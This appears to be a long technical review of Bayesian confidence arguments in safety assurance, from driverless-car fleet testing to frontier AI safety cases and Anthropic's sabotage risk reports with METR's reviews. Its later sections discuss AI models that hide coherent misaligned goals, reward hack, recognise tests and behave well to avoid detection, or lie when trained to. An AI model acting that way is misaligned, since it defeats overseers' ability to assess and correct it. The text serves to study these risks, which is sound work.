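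### Letting early operation earn permission for more

A company can also ask for permission in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider whether a fleet is likely to get through its next period of operation without a mishap. If the fleet has no mishap, the clean record justifies a longer period or a larger fleet. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation that a clean record supports at the required level of confidence.

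Their calculation uses Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case result for systems that may have no faults. The table gives the prior probability that an assessor must assign to the system having no faults in order to be 95% confident that it will have no future mishaps.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past clean operation | Prior probability of fault-freeness needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
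| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

A modest prior is enough only for a short next step.

A growing fleet reaches its confidence horizon sooner than a fixed one. In one example, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted environment, such as a mine, for 24 months. With a prior of 92%, those 120 vehicle-months of clean operation support 600 more, which would take the same five vehicles ten years. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

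When production runs at a constant rate from the start, total operation grows in proportion to the square of time. A record that supports k times as much future operation then covers √(k + 1) − 1 times as much future calendar time. If k is 5, a year of clean operation covers about the next 17 months.

Nobody can reasonably be 92% sure that a car for public roads has no relevant faults. Bishop and colleagues therefore treat a very low accident rate as equivalent to zero for a short time. In their example, the decision-maker is 80% sure that the car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence in each stage. Accident-free driving then justifies up to three times as much further driving, so one test car can become three after a month and nine after two. If the fleet stays at nine after the third month, its 13 vehicle-months of accident-free driving justify a little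 over four more months. Treating the rate as zero is a good approximation for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

The method stops working if a mishap occurs, because one failure reduces confidence in fault-freeness to zero. This is a reasonable response to an early accident, but even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents eventually. Updates are also a problem, because the model assumes that the vehicle does not change. Bishop and colleagues suggested combining staged deployment with improvement arguments, but had not yet worked out how.

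*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk to a British safety-engineering club, argues that such schemes expose road users to undue risk. It objects to arguments from accumulated mileage and to those that assume a system is "probably perfect", and says the phased release of updates has the same problem. The accompanying slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), state that testing without a driver is itself unsafe and that starting small will not fix this.

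The objection is strongest at the first stage. With a 92% prior and no record, the worst-case chance of a mishap is 8%, more than the 5% permitted at later stages. Road users in the pilot area therefore depend entirely on the prior being right. But if the 92% is well founded, the chance that a design fault ever causes a mishap is also at most 8%, no matter how large the fleet becomes. The disagreement is about whether the company has enough evidence for its prior before it starts. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* proposes that developers build confidence through the safety case instead of vehicle testing.

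### Doubts about whether tests are independent

A well-supported prior is not enough if the likelihood rests on wrong assumptions about the tests. In their paper on correlated tests, Salako and Zhao use a model with two unknowns: the probability that any given trial fails, and the probability that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If the two are equal, trials are independent. If the second is higher, failures cluster, as they might when driving conditions change suddenly and a car makes several mistakes in a row. If it is lower, failures tend to be isolated.

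Besides θ, the assessor states how likely it is that failures cluster and how likely it is that they are unusually isolated. CBI then finds the worst prior for both unknowns together. If no failures have occurred, doubt about clustering can make an enormous difference, while doubt about isolation makes almost none.

In one example, a system has passed 100,000 tests without failure, and the engineering goal is a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, CBI supports an upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 with 99% confidence. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the bound rises to about 1 in 10, roughly 2,000 times higher.

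Such a small doubt matters because a long clean run can favour the worse system, as in the earlier example of trials that all repeat the first result. Here the run almost triples the odds of the bad explanation against the good one, and a 99% claim allows only 1% doubt.

The effect is milder if the system might have no faults at all, because a fault-free system would always pass. For a nuclear protection system that is 70% likely to be fault-free, confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 never falls as clean tests accumulate. It does have a ceiling, which is very nearly

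θ ÷ (θ + d),

where d is the prior probability that failures cluster. With a d of 1%, the ceiling is 98.6%. With 5%, it is 93.3%, so no number of clean tests can bring this assessor to 95%.

This solution doesn't work for driverless cars, since hardly anyone expects their software to be fault-free. A few isolated deaths in a very long record would show that the miles do not all repeat one result, and confidence could eventually approach 100%. But if the assessor believes that failures cluster at least as strongly as that the car meets its goal, isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence at zero permanently.

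Salako and Zhao mention ordinary problems that could make each trial repeat the result of the one before. The test cases may happen to be easy, the program that generates them may never produce the inputs that cause failure, or the procedure for checking results may miss failures. Many assessors would find it hard to put the combined chance of such problems below 0.35%. More tests of the same kind will not show whether these problems are present, so the assessor needs separate evidence that the tests can reveal failures.

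### Logs that omit the type of failure

Test records can also be too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre a driverless car proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Some logs record that the monitor failed but not which type of failure occurred.

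Salako and Muhammad compare assessors who know the type of each failure with assessors who know only the total. All are 90% sure that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 in 10 billion, and want 95% confidence in a weaker bound. Some state the lowest failure probability they consider possible only for the total, and others state it for each type, at 1 in a quadrillion.

All the assessors need the same number of clean decisions if no failures have occurred, but their results can differ greatly after one failure. The table shows what happens when the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions.

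| What the log records | Lower limit stated for | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | Total, or each type | about 10 billion |
| Type of failure | Each type | about 10 trillion |
| Type of failure | Total only | no number is enough |

Suppose the failure was a false negative. An assessor who sees only "one failure" asks how likely a good monitor is to fail once in some way, which is quite likely over such a long record. An assessor who knows the type has to consider a good monitor whose few failures are almost all false positives. Such a monitor would hardly ever produce a false negative, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor is not that good. If the assessor has set a lower limit only for the total, a good monitor might never produce false negatives. The observed false negative rules that monitor out, and the worst-case confidence drops to zero.

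The assessor with the coarse log did everything CBI requires and still reached a much more optimistic answer. CBI guarantees the worst case only for the data and failure model the assessor gives it. Salako and Muhammad give the same explanation for Popov's finding that CBI can be too optimistic when it ignores driving conditions.

They also offer a remedy for assessors who cannot recover the missing details. The assessor calculates the worst-case confidence for every possible combination of failure types and uses the lowest. With two unlabelled failures, the assessor checks two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each. This is safe but can be very pessimistic, and an assessor who has stated a lower limit only for the total will get a confidence of zero.

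The size of the gap depends on the length of the record. If the monitor had failed after only 69 million clean decisions, then under the same assumptions an assessor who knew the type of failure would need at most about 5% more clean decisions than one who did not, provided each had set a limit for each type. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second would need 25 million hours of driving to reach 900 billion decisions. The permanent loss of confidence, however, can follow a single failure at any point. It comes as much from the thin prior as from the log, because the assessor never ruled out a good monitor that makes only one kind of mistake.

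The type of failure is hard to record. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other road users would have reacted, and the answer depends on their simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume in their model that the type of failure is always recorded correctly.

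## From 2024: putting numbers on confidence in frontier AI safety cases

Safety cases became common in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Before then, developers in these industries had mostly shown that a product followed set design rules, which critics said did not make them examine the safety of the whole system. By 2024, governments, academics and AI companies were considering safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks (company-wide policies for managing severe risks), and four had done so. Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers also write a safety case for each system, explaining why a system that complies with the framework is safe enough.

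In Buhl and colleagues' proposal, the developer writes the safety case and someone inside or outside the company reviews it. A regulator might both review it and make the final decision. They warned that methods for writing safety cases were at an early stage, and that companies and regulators still had to build the capacity to review them. They also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, though most practitioners there consider them effective.

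In one sketch of a frontier AI safety case, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody could check this from experience, since 95% classical confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event. The sketch relies instead on an "inability argument", meaning that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried. The developer also explains how confident it is in each step of the argument.

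### Seven components for 95% confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work out how high those confidence levels would have to be. They used Assurance 2.0, a general method for safety cases by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. An assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, then looks for "defeaters", or doubts that could undermine it, and decides whether any that remain are acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby apply probabilities only to arguments that have passed the soundness check.

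Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Part of that argument concerns new kinds of cyberattack, which nobody can test for in advance. In their expanded version, the developer therefore claims that it would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on three steps, each with its own evidence and a supporting assumption, such as that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues invented the probabilities below to illustrate the calculation.

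| Step | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the supporting assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The company takes the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% |

The seventh component is the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay, which they put at 80%.

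Assurance 2.0 has two rules for combining such figures. The product rule multiplies them, which gives about 17% in this example. The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts the total doubt across all components from 100%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the result is negative and the assessor reports zero.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each component would need for the seven together to reach 95%. If all seven are equal, both rules give about 99.3%:

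0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952 and 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951.

This covers only a small part of a safety case. If a full case had 100 components at 99.3% confidence each, the product rule would give about 50% overall. To reach 95%, each component would need about 99.95%.

The product rule is exact only if the components are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds does not change the probability of the others. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the components in their own example are independent, because all three steps may depend on the same team and budget. The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't need independence, although they describe it as assuming it, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. If seven components each have a 99.3% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is therefore at least 95.1%. It is at most 99.3%, which is the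 figure if they would all fail together. For the invented figures in the table, the possible range is 0 to 60%, so the product rule's 17% comes largely from assuming independence.

Both rules also treat every component as necessary, so an author who makes an argument more thorough by stating another uncertain assumption lowers its score, even though the argument already relied on that assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the score by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

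### Language models as an expert panel

Barrett and colleagues did not have access to human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to supply the probabilities, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The process ended when the estimates roughly agreed, or after five rounds.

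Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, meaning they were closer to how often the events happened. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would turn out to be justified. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. When they ran the process ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

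They count this reproducibility as an advantage over human judgement. But 50 copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The panel also tended to avoid extreme probabilities, while the seven-component argument needs 99.3%. Any forecaster would have to be right 427 times in a row to show, with 95% classical confidence, that its error rate at that level is no higher than 0.7%.

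Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible absolute numbers are very hard to obtain, and agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that the method is more useful for comparisons. In the example, if the developer answers the main doubt about detecting attacks and confidence in that evidence rises from 60% to 85%, overall confidence rises from 17% to 25%. If the developer instead answers a doubt about the shutdown evidence and confidence in it rises from 80% to 90%, overall confidence reaches only 20%. Under the product rule, detection remains the better place to start even if the other five figures are badly wrong. Safety practitioners also seem sceptical of absolute numbers. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantified confidence and only one had a positive view.

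### A probability in the claim and a probability about the argument

The reactor's developers claimed that it would fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. That probability is part of the argument and describes the system. The probabilities in Barrett and colleagues' example express how far an assessor trusts the argument's evidence and reasoning. Barrett and colleagues compare the distinction to a weather forecaster who says tomorrow will probably be sunny and also knows from past results how often such forecasts are right.

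A decision-maker needs both. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a serious cyber incident is at most 1 in 1,000 per year, and a reviewer has 95% confidence in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the reviewer has no limit on the risk. The worst-case formula that Bishop and colleagues used in 2011, θε + (1 − θ), gives 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 5.1% per year. Almost all of this comes from doubt about the argument, so making the claim ten times stricter would hardly change it.

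Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability inside the argument when the aim is a numerical claim about the system. The developer must then justify the number with evidence about that system rather than derive it from a general rule for adding up doubts. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer might have more confidence in a weaker claim of this kind than in an unqualified statement that the risk is acceptable, but they leave the comparison to future work.

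### Where priors enter unannounced

The probability of each of the seven components given the evidence is a posterior, so it depends on what the assessor believed beforehand, even though no component is labelled a "prior". Suppose the evidence for a claim multiplies the odds in its favour by ten. An assessor who ends at 99.3% must have started at about 93%. One who started at 50% would end at 91%, and seven components at 91% give only 51% under the product rule.

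Assurance 2.0 does deal with this when assessors weigh the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby ask them to compare the posterior with the prior, for example by subtracting one from the other, to see whether the evidence changed their confidence. However, Bloomfield and Rushby set no general threshold for this difference, and the rules for combining components use only the posterior. A reader who sees 99.3% in the finished case cannot tell whether it came from strong evidence or from an author who was nearly certain from the start.

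The list of doubts also contains a prior, because the calculation assigns zero probability to any doubt left off the list. Barrett and colleagues note that their own example considers only financial losses. They recommend that outsiders search for defeaters, since developers who want to release a system have a motive to find it safe. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

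The third hidden prior is the belief that tests resemble use. A shutdown drill is good evidence only if managers would act the same way during a real emergency, when taking the model offline costs the company money. The example assigns this a 70% probability, but no number of successful drills would show whether that figure is right. Anthropic's risk reports of 2025 and 2026 state some prior expectations openly, whereas in a case like this one a reviewer has to find them.

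### Bayesian estimates of how often a model fails

When a component concerns how often a model fails, developers can replace some judgement with repeated trials. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) adapt software reliability methods for this purpose. They divide a model's work into domains such as coding and reasoning, then divide each domain into narrower types of task.

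The success rate for each type of task has a Beta prior with mean μ and strength ν. The strength works like a number of imaginary earlier tasks. After C successes in N real tasks, the estimated success rate is

(μν + C) ÷ (ν + N).

All the task types in a domain share the same μ and ν, so results on one type affect the estimates for the others. The assessor doesn't know μ and ν, so she also states priors for them. As in imprecise probability, she gives the parameters of those priors as ranges, and the method reports the resulting range of posteriors. It then averages the success rates, weighted by how often users bring each type of task. If the overall success rate is p, the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure is pⁿ.

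Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two sets of coding problems and two of reading questions. With the weights they gave the four sets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an overall success rate of about 81%. At that rate, it has about a 12% chance of succeeding at ten tasks in a row.

In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6%, 1,900 test results and the correct usage weights gave a central estimate between 57.4% and 58.2%, depending on the prior. With ten times as much data, the choice of prior hardly mattered. This is reassuring for ordinary errors, which the simulated model made on 41% of tasks. But for a harm that might occur once in a million tasks, 1,900 tests would almost certainly show no cases of it, and the estimate would depend mostly on the prior.

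Translating a belief into a prior can easily go wrong, as an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues shows. An assessor thinks that a model's average success rate in a domain is between 80% and 90%. The example represents this with a Beta prior whose first parameter lies between 8 and 18 and whose second lies between 2 and 4. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, so these ranges also allow a mean of 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. An assessor who used them would include much more pessimistic priors than intended.

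### The same prompt, many times

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single run shows little about how often it fails. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt its own Beta prior and update it with repeated runs. They use the posteriors to calculate the average pass rate, the number of prompts whose pass rate exceeds a chosen threshold, and the pass rate of the worst prompt.

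A small OpenAI model answered 17 of 27 web-search questions correctly in a single run, but after repeated runs, the most likely number it would answer correctly more than 90% of the time was only six. GPT-4o-mini nearly always refused most of a set of 100 harmful requests, but the posterior probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time was 90%. An attacker needs only one such prompt, and an average refusal rate would largely hide it.

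Repeated runs are expensive, so Kher and colleagues choose each prompt by how much they expect its result to reduce the remaining uncertainty. On the two tests of AI agents, this took 43–44% fewer runs on average than going through the prompts in turn. It gave no clear advantage on the harmful requests with a refusal threshold of 95%, because most prompts behaved alike and needed many runs to show that their refusal rates exceeded the threshold.

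Kher and colleagues' method treats the prompts as independent, which strongly affects worst-case results. Suppose a model refuses all of 100 harmful prompts 50 times each, and the assessor starts with a separate uniform prior for each prompt. The probability that any one prompt has a true refusal rate below 95% is 0.95⁵¹, or about 7%. The probability that at least one of the 100 prompts does is then 99.9%, even though the model refused all 5,000 times. A prior that let results on one prompt inform the others, like the shared priors of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, could give a much lower figure. Kher and colleagues suggest this as future work. They make no claim about prompts outside the test set.

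### Bounds without a prior

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use no priors. For one fixed prompt, they look for upper and lower limits on the chance of a harmful answer. One of their methods is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a classical confidence interval from 1934. If none of n answers is harmful, the 95% interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). An upper limit of 1 in a million therefore requires about 3.7 million answers, all harmless.

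Nazeri and colleagues' new method gives a lower limit on the chance of harm that holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers can search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities, and the true chance of harm must be at least that total. The method guides the search with patterns in the model's internal activity that tend to accompany harmful answers. If the guide is poor, the limit will be too low to be useful, but it will still be correct.

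In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, and the classical interval ran from zero to 5.2%. With the same amount of computing, the search established a guaranteed lower limit of about 4 in 10 million. Such a limit can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

The upper limit in that experiment is more than 100,000 times the lower one. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would still have to judge where the true value lies in that range, which again requires a prior. The method also assumes that a classifier labels harmful answers correctly, and in several experiments the classifier only looked for words on a list. A limit for one prompt does not show how often users will send that prompt or a more dangerous one.

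### Why the failure rate does not stay constant

Users of a language model can change the chance of failure that the reactor model treats as constant, and some do so deliberately. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The attacker can then look for prompts that work more often and share them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues separate reliability from security for this reason. Their method measures failures in ordinary use, while a security assessment must start with an explicit description of the attacker.

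Even harmless changes in use can make an old estimate wrong. GPT-4o answered 91% of one set of reading questions correctly, but only 55% of a harder set. If 10% of the questions it gets are from the harder set, its overall success rate is 87%. If 90% are, the rate falls to 59%, although the model has not changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also limit their method to separate tasks in fresh sessions. They exclude agents that carry memory from one task to the next, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

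A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem, because it can make good results uninformative. Take the earlier example of a good system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and a bad one that fails on just over 1 in 1,000. Suppose the bad system recognises nine tests out of ten and never fails on those, while the good system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The good system passes 10,000 tests with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the bad one with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰. Both are about 0.37, so the record does not favour either. The doubtful assessor, who would otherwise have gone from 10% to 99.9% confidence, stays at 10%, and more tests of the same kind would not help. The value of the record as evidence therefore depends on the assessor's prior belief that the model can recognise tests.

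### Acting on the most worrying plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that runs while an AI system is operating, whereas the methods above assess a model before release. The check uses many hypotheses about how the world works, each of which gives its own probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It finds the most worrying hypothesis that remains plausible given the data, and blocks the action if the risk under that hypothesis is too high. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would instead average the probabilities of harm, weighting each by how probable its hypothesis is.

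A simplified version of one of their results shows what "plausible" has to mean. Unlucky data can make the true hypothesis look unlikely, but the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior probability is at most δ. A check that keeps every hypothesis whose posterior is above δ times its prior therefore keeps the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the highest risk among the hypotheses it keeps is at least as high as the true risk. This holds even if the data are not independent, provided that one of the hypotheses is true.

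Suppose an action has a 1 in a million chance of causing harm under one hypothesis and a 30% chance under a second. The developer gives the second hypothesis a prior of 1% and sets δ at 5%, so the check keeps any hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.05%. The data then favour the first hypothesis by ten to one, which lowers the second to about 0.1%. The average risk is only 3 in 10,000, but the second hypothesis is still above the cut-off, so the check uses 30% and blocks the action.

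If the developer had started with a prior of 0.1% on the dangerous hypothesis and used the same cut-off, the posterior would have been about 0.01%. The check would have dropped the hypothesis and allowed the action. To keep the 95% guarantee if that hypothesis is true, the developer would have to lower the cut-off tenfold too. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so the cut-off has to be low enough for every danger the developer wants to cover. A lower cut-off also blocks more harmless actions. A danger with a prior of zero can never trigger the check. Unlike conservative Bayesian inference, this check takes one prior as given, so whoever supplies it decides which dangers the check takes into account.

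## 2025 and 2026: developers' prior expectations in misalignment risk reports

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published its prior on misalignment in a separate section. Before that, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which they assessed the risk that Claude models might act on misaligned goals in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not entirely negligible. Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4 and left out most of the evidence from after that model's release, so that the analysis could carry over to later models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also applied the conclusion to future models within a stated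 scope.

The next report, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, relied much more on what had happened after release. It covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and its argument opens with a claim headed "Prior expectations". Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, has the same heading and the same three supports.

### A prior, some data and a likelihood

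Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by skewing the results of AI safety research. Anthropic worries most about "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which a model would pursue across many situations while taking opportunities to avoid discovery. It also considers models that become dangerous only in narrow circumstances, and admits that its case against that possibility is weaker.

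The argument that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent goals rests on three claims, which correspond roughly to the parts of a Bayesian calculation:

- Any model that Anthropic trains by its current standard practices in the near future is "relatively unlikely" to have such goals. This is the prior.
- Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them. This is the data.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. This concerns the likelihood, because it determines how probable a clean result would be if the model were misaligned.

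Anthropic also claims that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out complex long-term plans, which supports the case that Anthropic's safeguards would stop it from doing ambitious harm. Anthropic considers none of the three claims about goals sufficient alone, but believes that together they make the chance of dangerous coherent goals very low. However, it gives no number for "relatively unlikely", which could reasonably mean a probability of 1% or 20%.

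### Three grounds for the prior

Anthropic started with the record of its earlier models. They had been widely used, including for some fairly high-stakes work, and the company had seen none of the warning signs it would have expected if any of them had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals. It thought Opus 4.6 was so similar in training and capabilities to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that dangerous goals were "very unlikely". This claim is stronger than the general one about models from the same process.

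Anthropic says the argument works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs despite close study. The company therefore can't use it to declare all its future models safe in advance. Someone might also poison the training data, which could change a model's goals even if the training were otherwise the same.

The report also considers a model that decides it cannot risk getting caught and behaves well for months after its release. The record would be poor evidence that a model is not doing this. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that models at or below the current frontier would reach that strategy without intermediate failures that gave a warning. This is another prior expectation, about the order in which problems appear. The record of earlier models can support it only if those models were not following the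 same strategy.

The second ground is that training does little to encourage dangerous goals. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an "environment", and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Anthropic says its environments are generally too narrow to reward power-seeking directly, and that it avoids extremely long tasks and tasks that act on the real world.

Anthropic had no precise definition of "narrow", so it asked Opus 4.5 to score each environment from 0 (no concern) to 100 (highly concerning) on how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to optimise the wider world. It gave the model detailed information about each environment, including the full training code. The scan failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. These scores are reassuring only if the scan would give a high score to an environment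 that does reward power-seeking.

Anthropic thinks a likelier route to dangerous goals begins with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task as intended. Its earlier research had found that reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate the exploit with bad character. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 showed no significantly higher rate of such behaviour than earlier models, despite much more reinforcement learning, except for a moderate increase in over-eager behaviour when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. The company had also trained the model to have traits such as honesty and warmth.

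The last ground comes from attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic's researchers succeeded, but small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. One model misbehaved only in some settings. Models trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted it when pressed. In another project, the researchers used heavy-handed methods to instil a coherent hidden objective, then needed intensive further training to stop the model from readily confessing it.

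These experiments are evidence that Anthropic is unlikely to create a subtle schemer through a small mistake. They are weaker evidence about large changes in training. Most of them also used older models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 is more capable and coherent.

### METR agreed, with reservations

In March 2026, METR accepted the prior in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. It rated the evidence and reasoning for the prior as sufficient, and agreed that models from Anthropic's current process were relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals.

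METR did not accept the stronger inference from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. After learning more from Anthropic about the changes in scale and training, and making its own measurements, it thought the differences might be large enough that the older model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the new one. Zhao and colleagues had represented the same difficulty with φ for a driverless car after an update. If there is a 2% chance that the changes introduced dangerous goals, the prior probability that Opus 4.6 has such goals cannot fall below about 2%, however good Opus 4.5's record is.

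METR also saw some tension between Anthropic's account of its training and the misbehaviour testers had observed in Opus 4.6. METR counted this misbehaviour as weak evidence that the model had some misaligned goals, though it was not a strong sign of a coherent hidden goal.

METR had at first been more worried about the scan of training environments. Anthropic disclosed privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and that staff had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. After seeing this and the results of further scans, METR reduced its objection from "significant" to "minor". It still wanted the scan's instructions to include a more explicit question about what the scoring rewarded.

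METR's main doubts were about the other parts of the argument. It was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding its goals, because it expected models to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios. It also found little convincing evidence about the upper limit of the model's autonomous abilities. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

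That last piece of evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Similarly, in Bishop and colleagues' scheme for using early operation to justify later operation, the first stage has to rely on the prior. The weeks of use may not have been very informative either. If a misaligned model had a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in that time, seeing no incident would reduce a 1% probability of misalignment to 0.7%, and a 20% probability to 15%.

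### What a clean assessment can do

Let q be the prior probability that a model has dangerous goals, and s the probability that the assessment would catch it if it did. For simplicity, suppose that a model without such goals always gets a clean result. After a clean result, the probability that the model is misaligned is

q(1 − s) ÷ [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)].

With a prior of 1% and a 90% chance of detection, this is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.99), or about 0.1%. The table gives the results for other values.

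| Prior probability of misalignment | After a clean result, 50% detection | After a clean result, 90% detection | After a clean result, 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |

A clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1 − s, where s is the chance that the assessment detects a misaligned model. A 90% chance of detection therefore divides the odds by ten, whatever the prior. To lower the probability of misalignment from 20% to 0.1%, the assessment would have to detect 99.6% of misaligned models.

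The detection probability is hard to know. An assessor could estimate it by hiding goals in models and measuring how often auditors find them, but the resulting rate could easily be too high. The models in Anthropic's experiments mostly confessed unless their trainers had worked to prevent it, and a model that had learned to conceal its goals without help might be much harder to catch.

The detection rate also falls if misaligned models can recognise tests. Suppose the assessment would catch 90% of misaligned models that mistook it for real use, but there is a 45% chance that a misaligned model recognises it as a test and behaves well throughout. The overall detection rate is then 0.55 × 0.90, or about 50%, which corresponds to the table's first column of results. Only a misaligned model's ability to recognise tests and act on it matters here, since an aligned model has no reason to change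 its behaviour when it recognises one.

Real assessments also usually find some misbehaviour. METR objected that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would be compatible with dangerous coherent goals. Without that, nobody can tell how much the observed lapses should count as evidence of misalignment. Suppose they are twice as likely from a misaligned model as from an aligned one, and the assessment otherwise has a 90% detection rate. The odds of misalignment then fall by a factor of five instead of ten, so the 1% prior becomes 0.2% and the 20% prior becomes 4.8%. If the lapses are equally likely from both kinds of model, the odds still fall by a factor of ten.

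### Is the same record counted twice?

Developers can properly use a predecessor's record in the prior for a new model, since the posterior from one round of evidence is supposed to become the prior for the next. They make a mistake if they then count the same evidence again as new.

The Opus 4.6 report uses some of the same evidence, at least to a small extent, both to set the prior and to update it. Its section on prior expectations is about any model that Anthropic might train by its current methods, yet it cites the rate of reward hacking in Opus 4.6 itself. It also cites the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 as evidence that the character training worked. The next claim cites the same assessment as the evidence that should update the prior.

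Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability of misalignment and runs an assessment that detects misalignment 80% of the time. A clean result lowers the probability to 2.2%. If the assessor has already used that result to choose a prior of 2.2% and then applies it again, the probability falls to 0.44%. Anthropic does not calculate a probability this way, so the error in its report has no definite size. Anthropic could easily fix it by moving everything about Opus 4.6 out of the prior.

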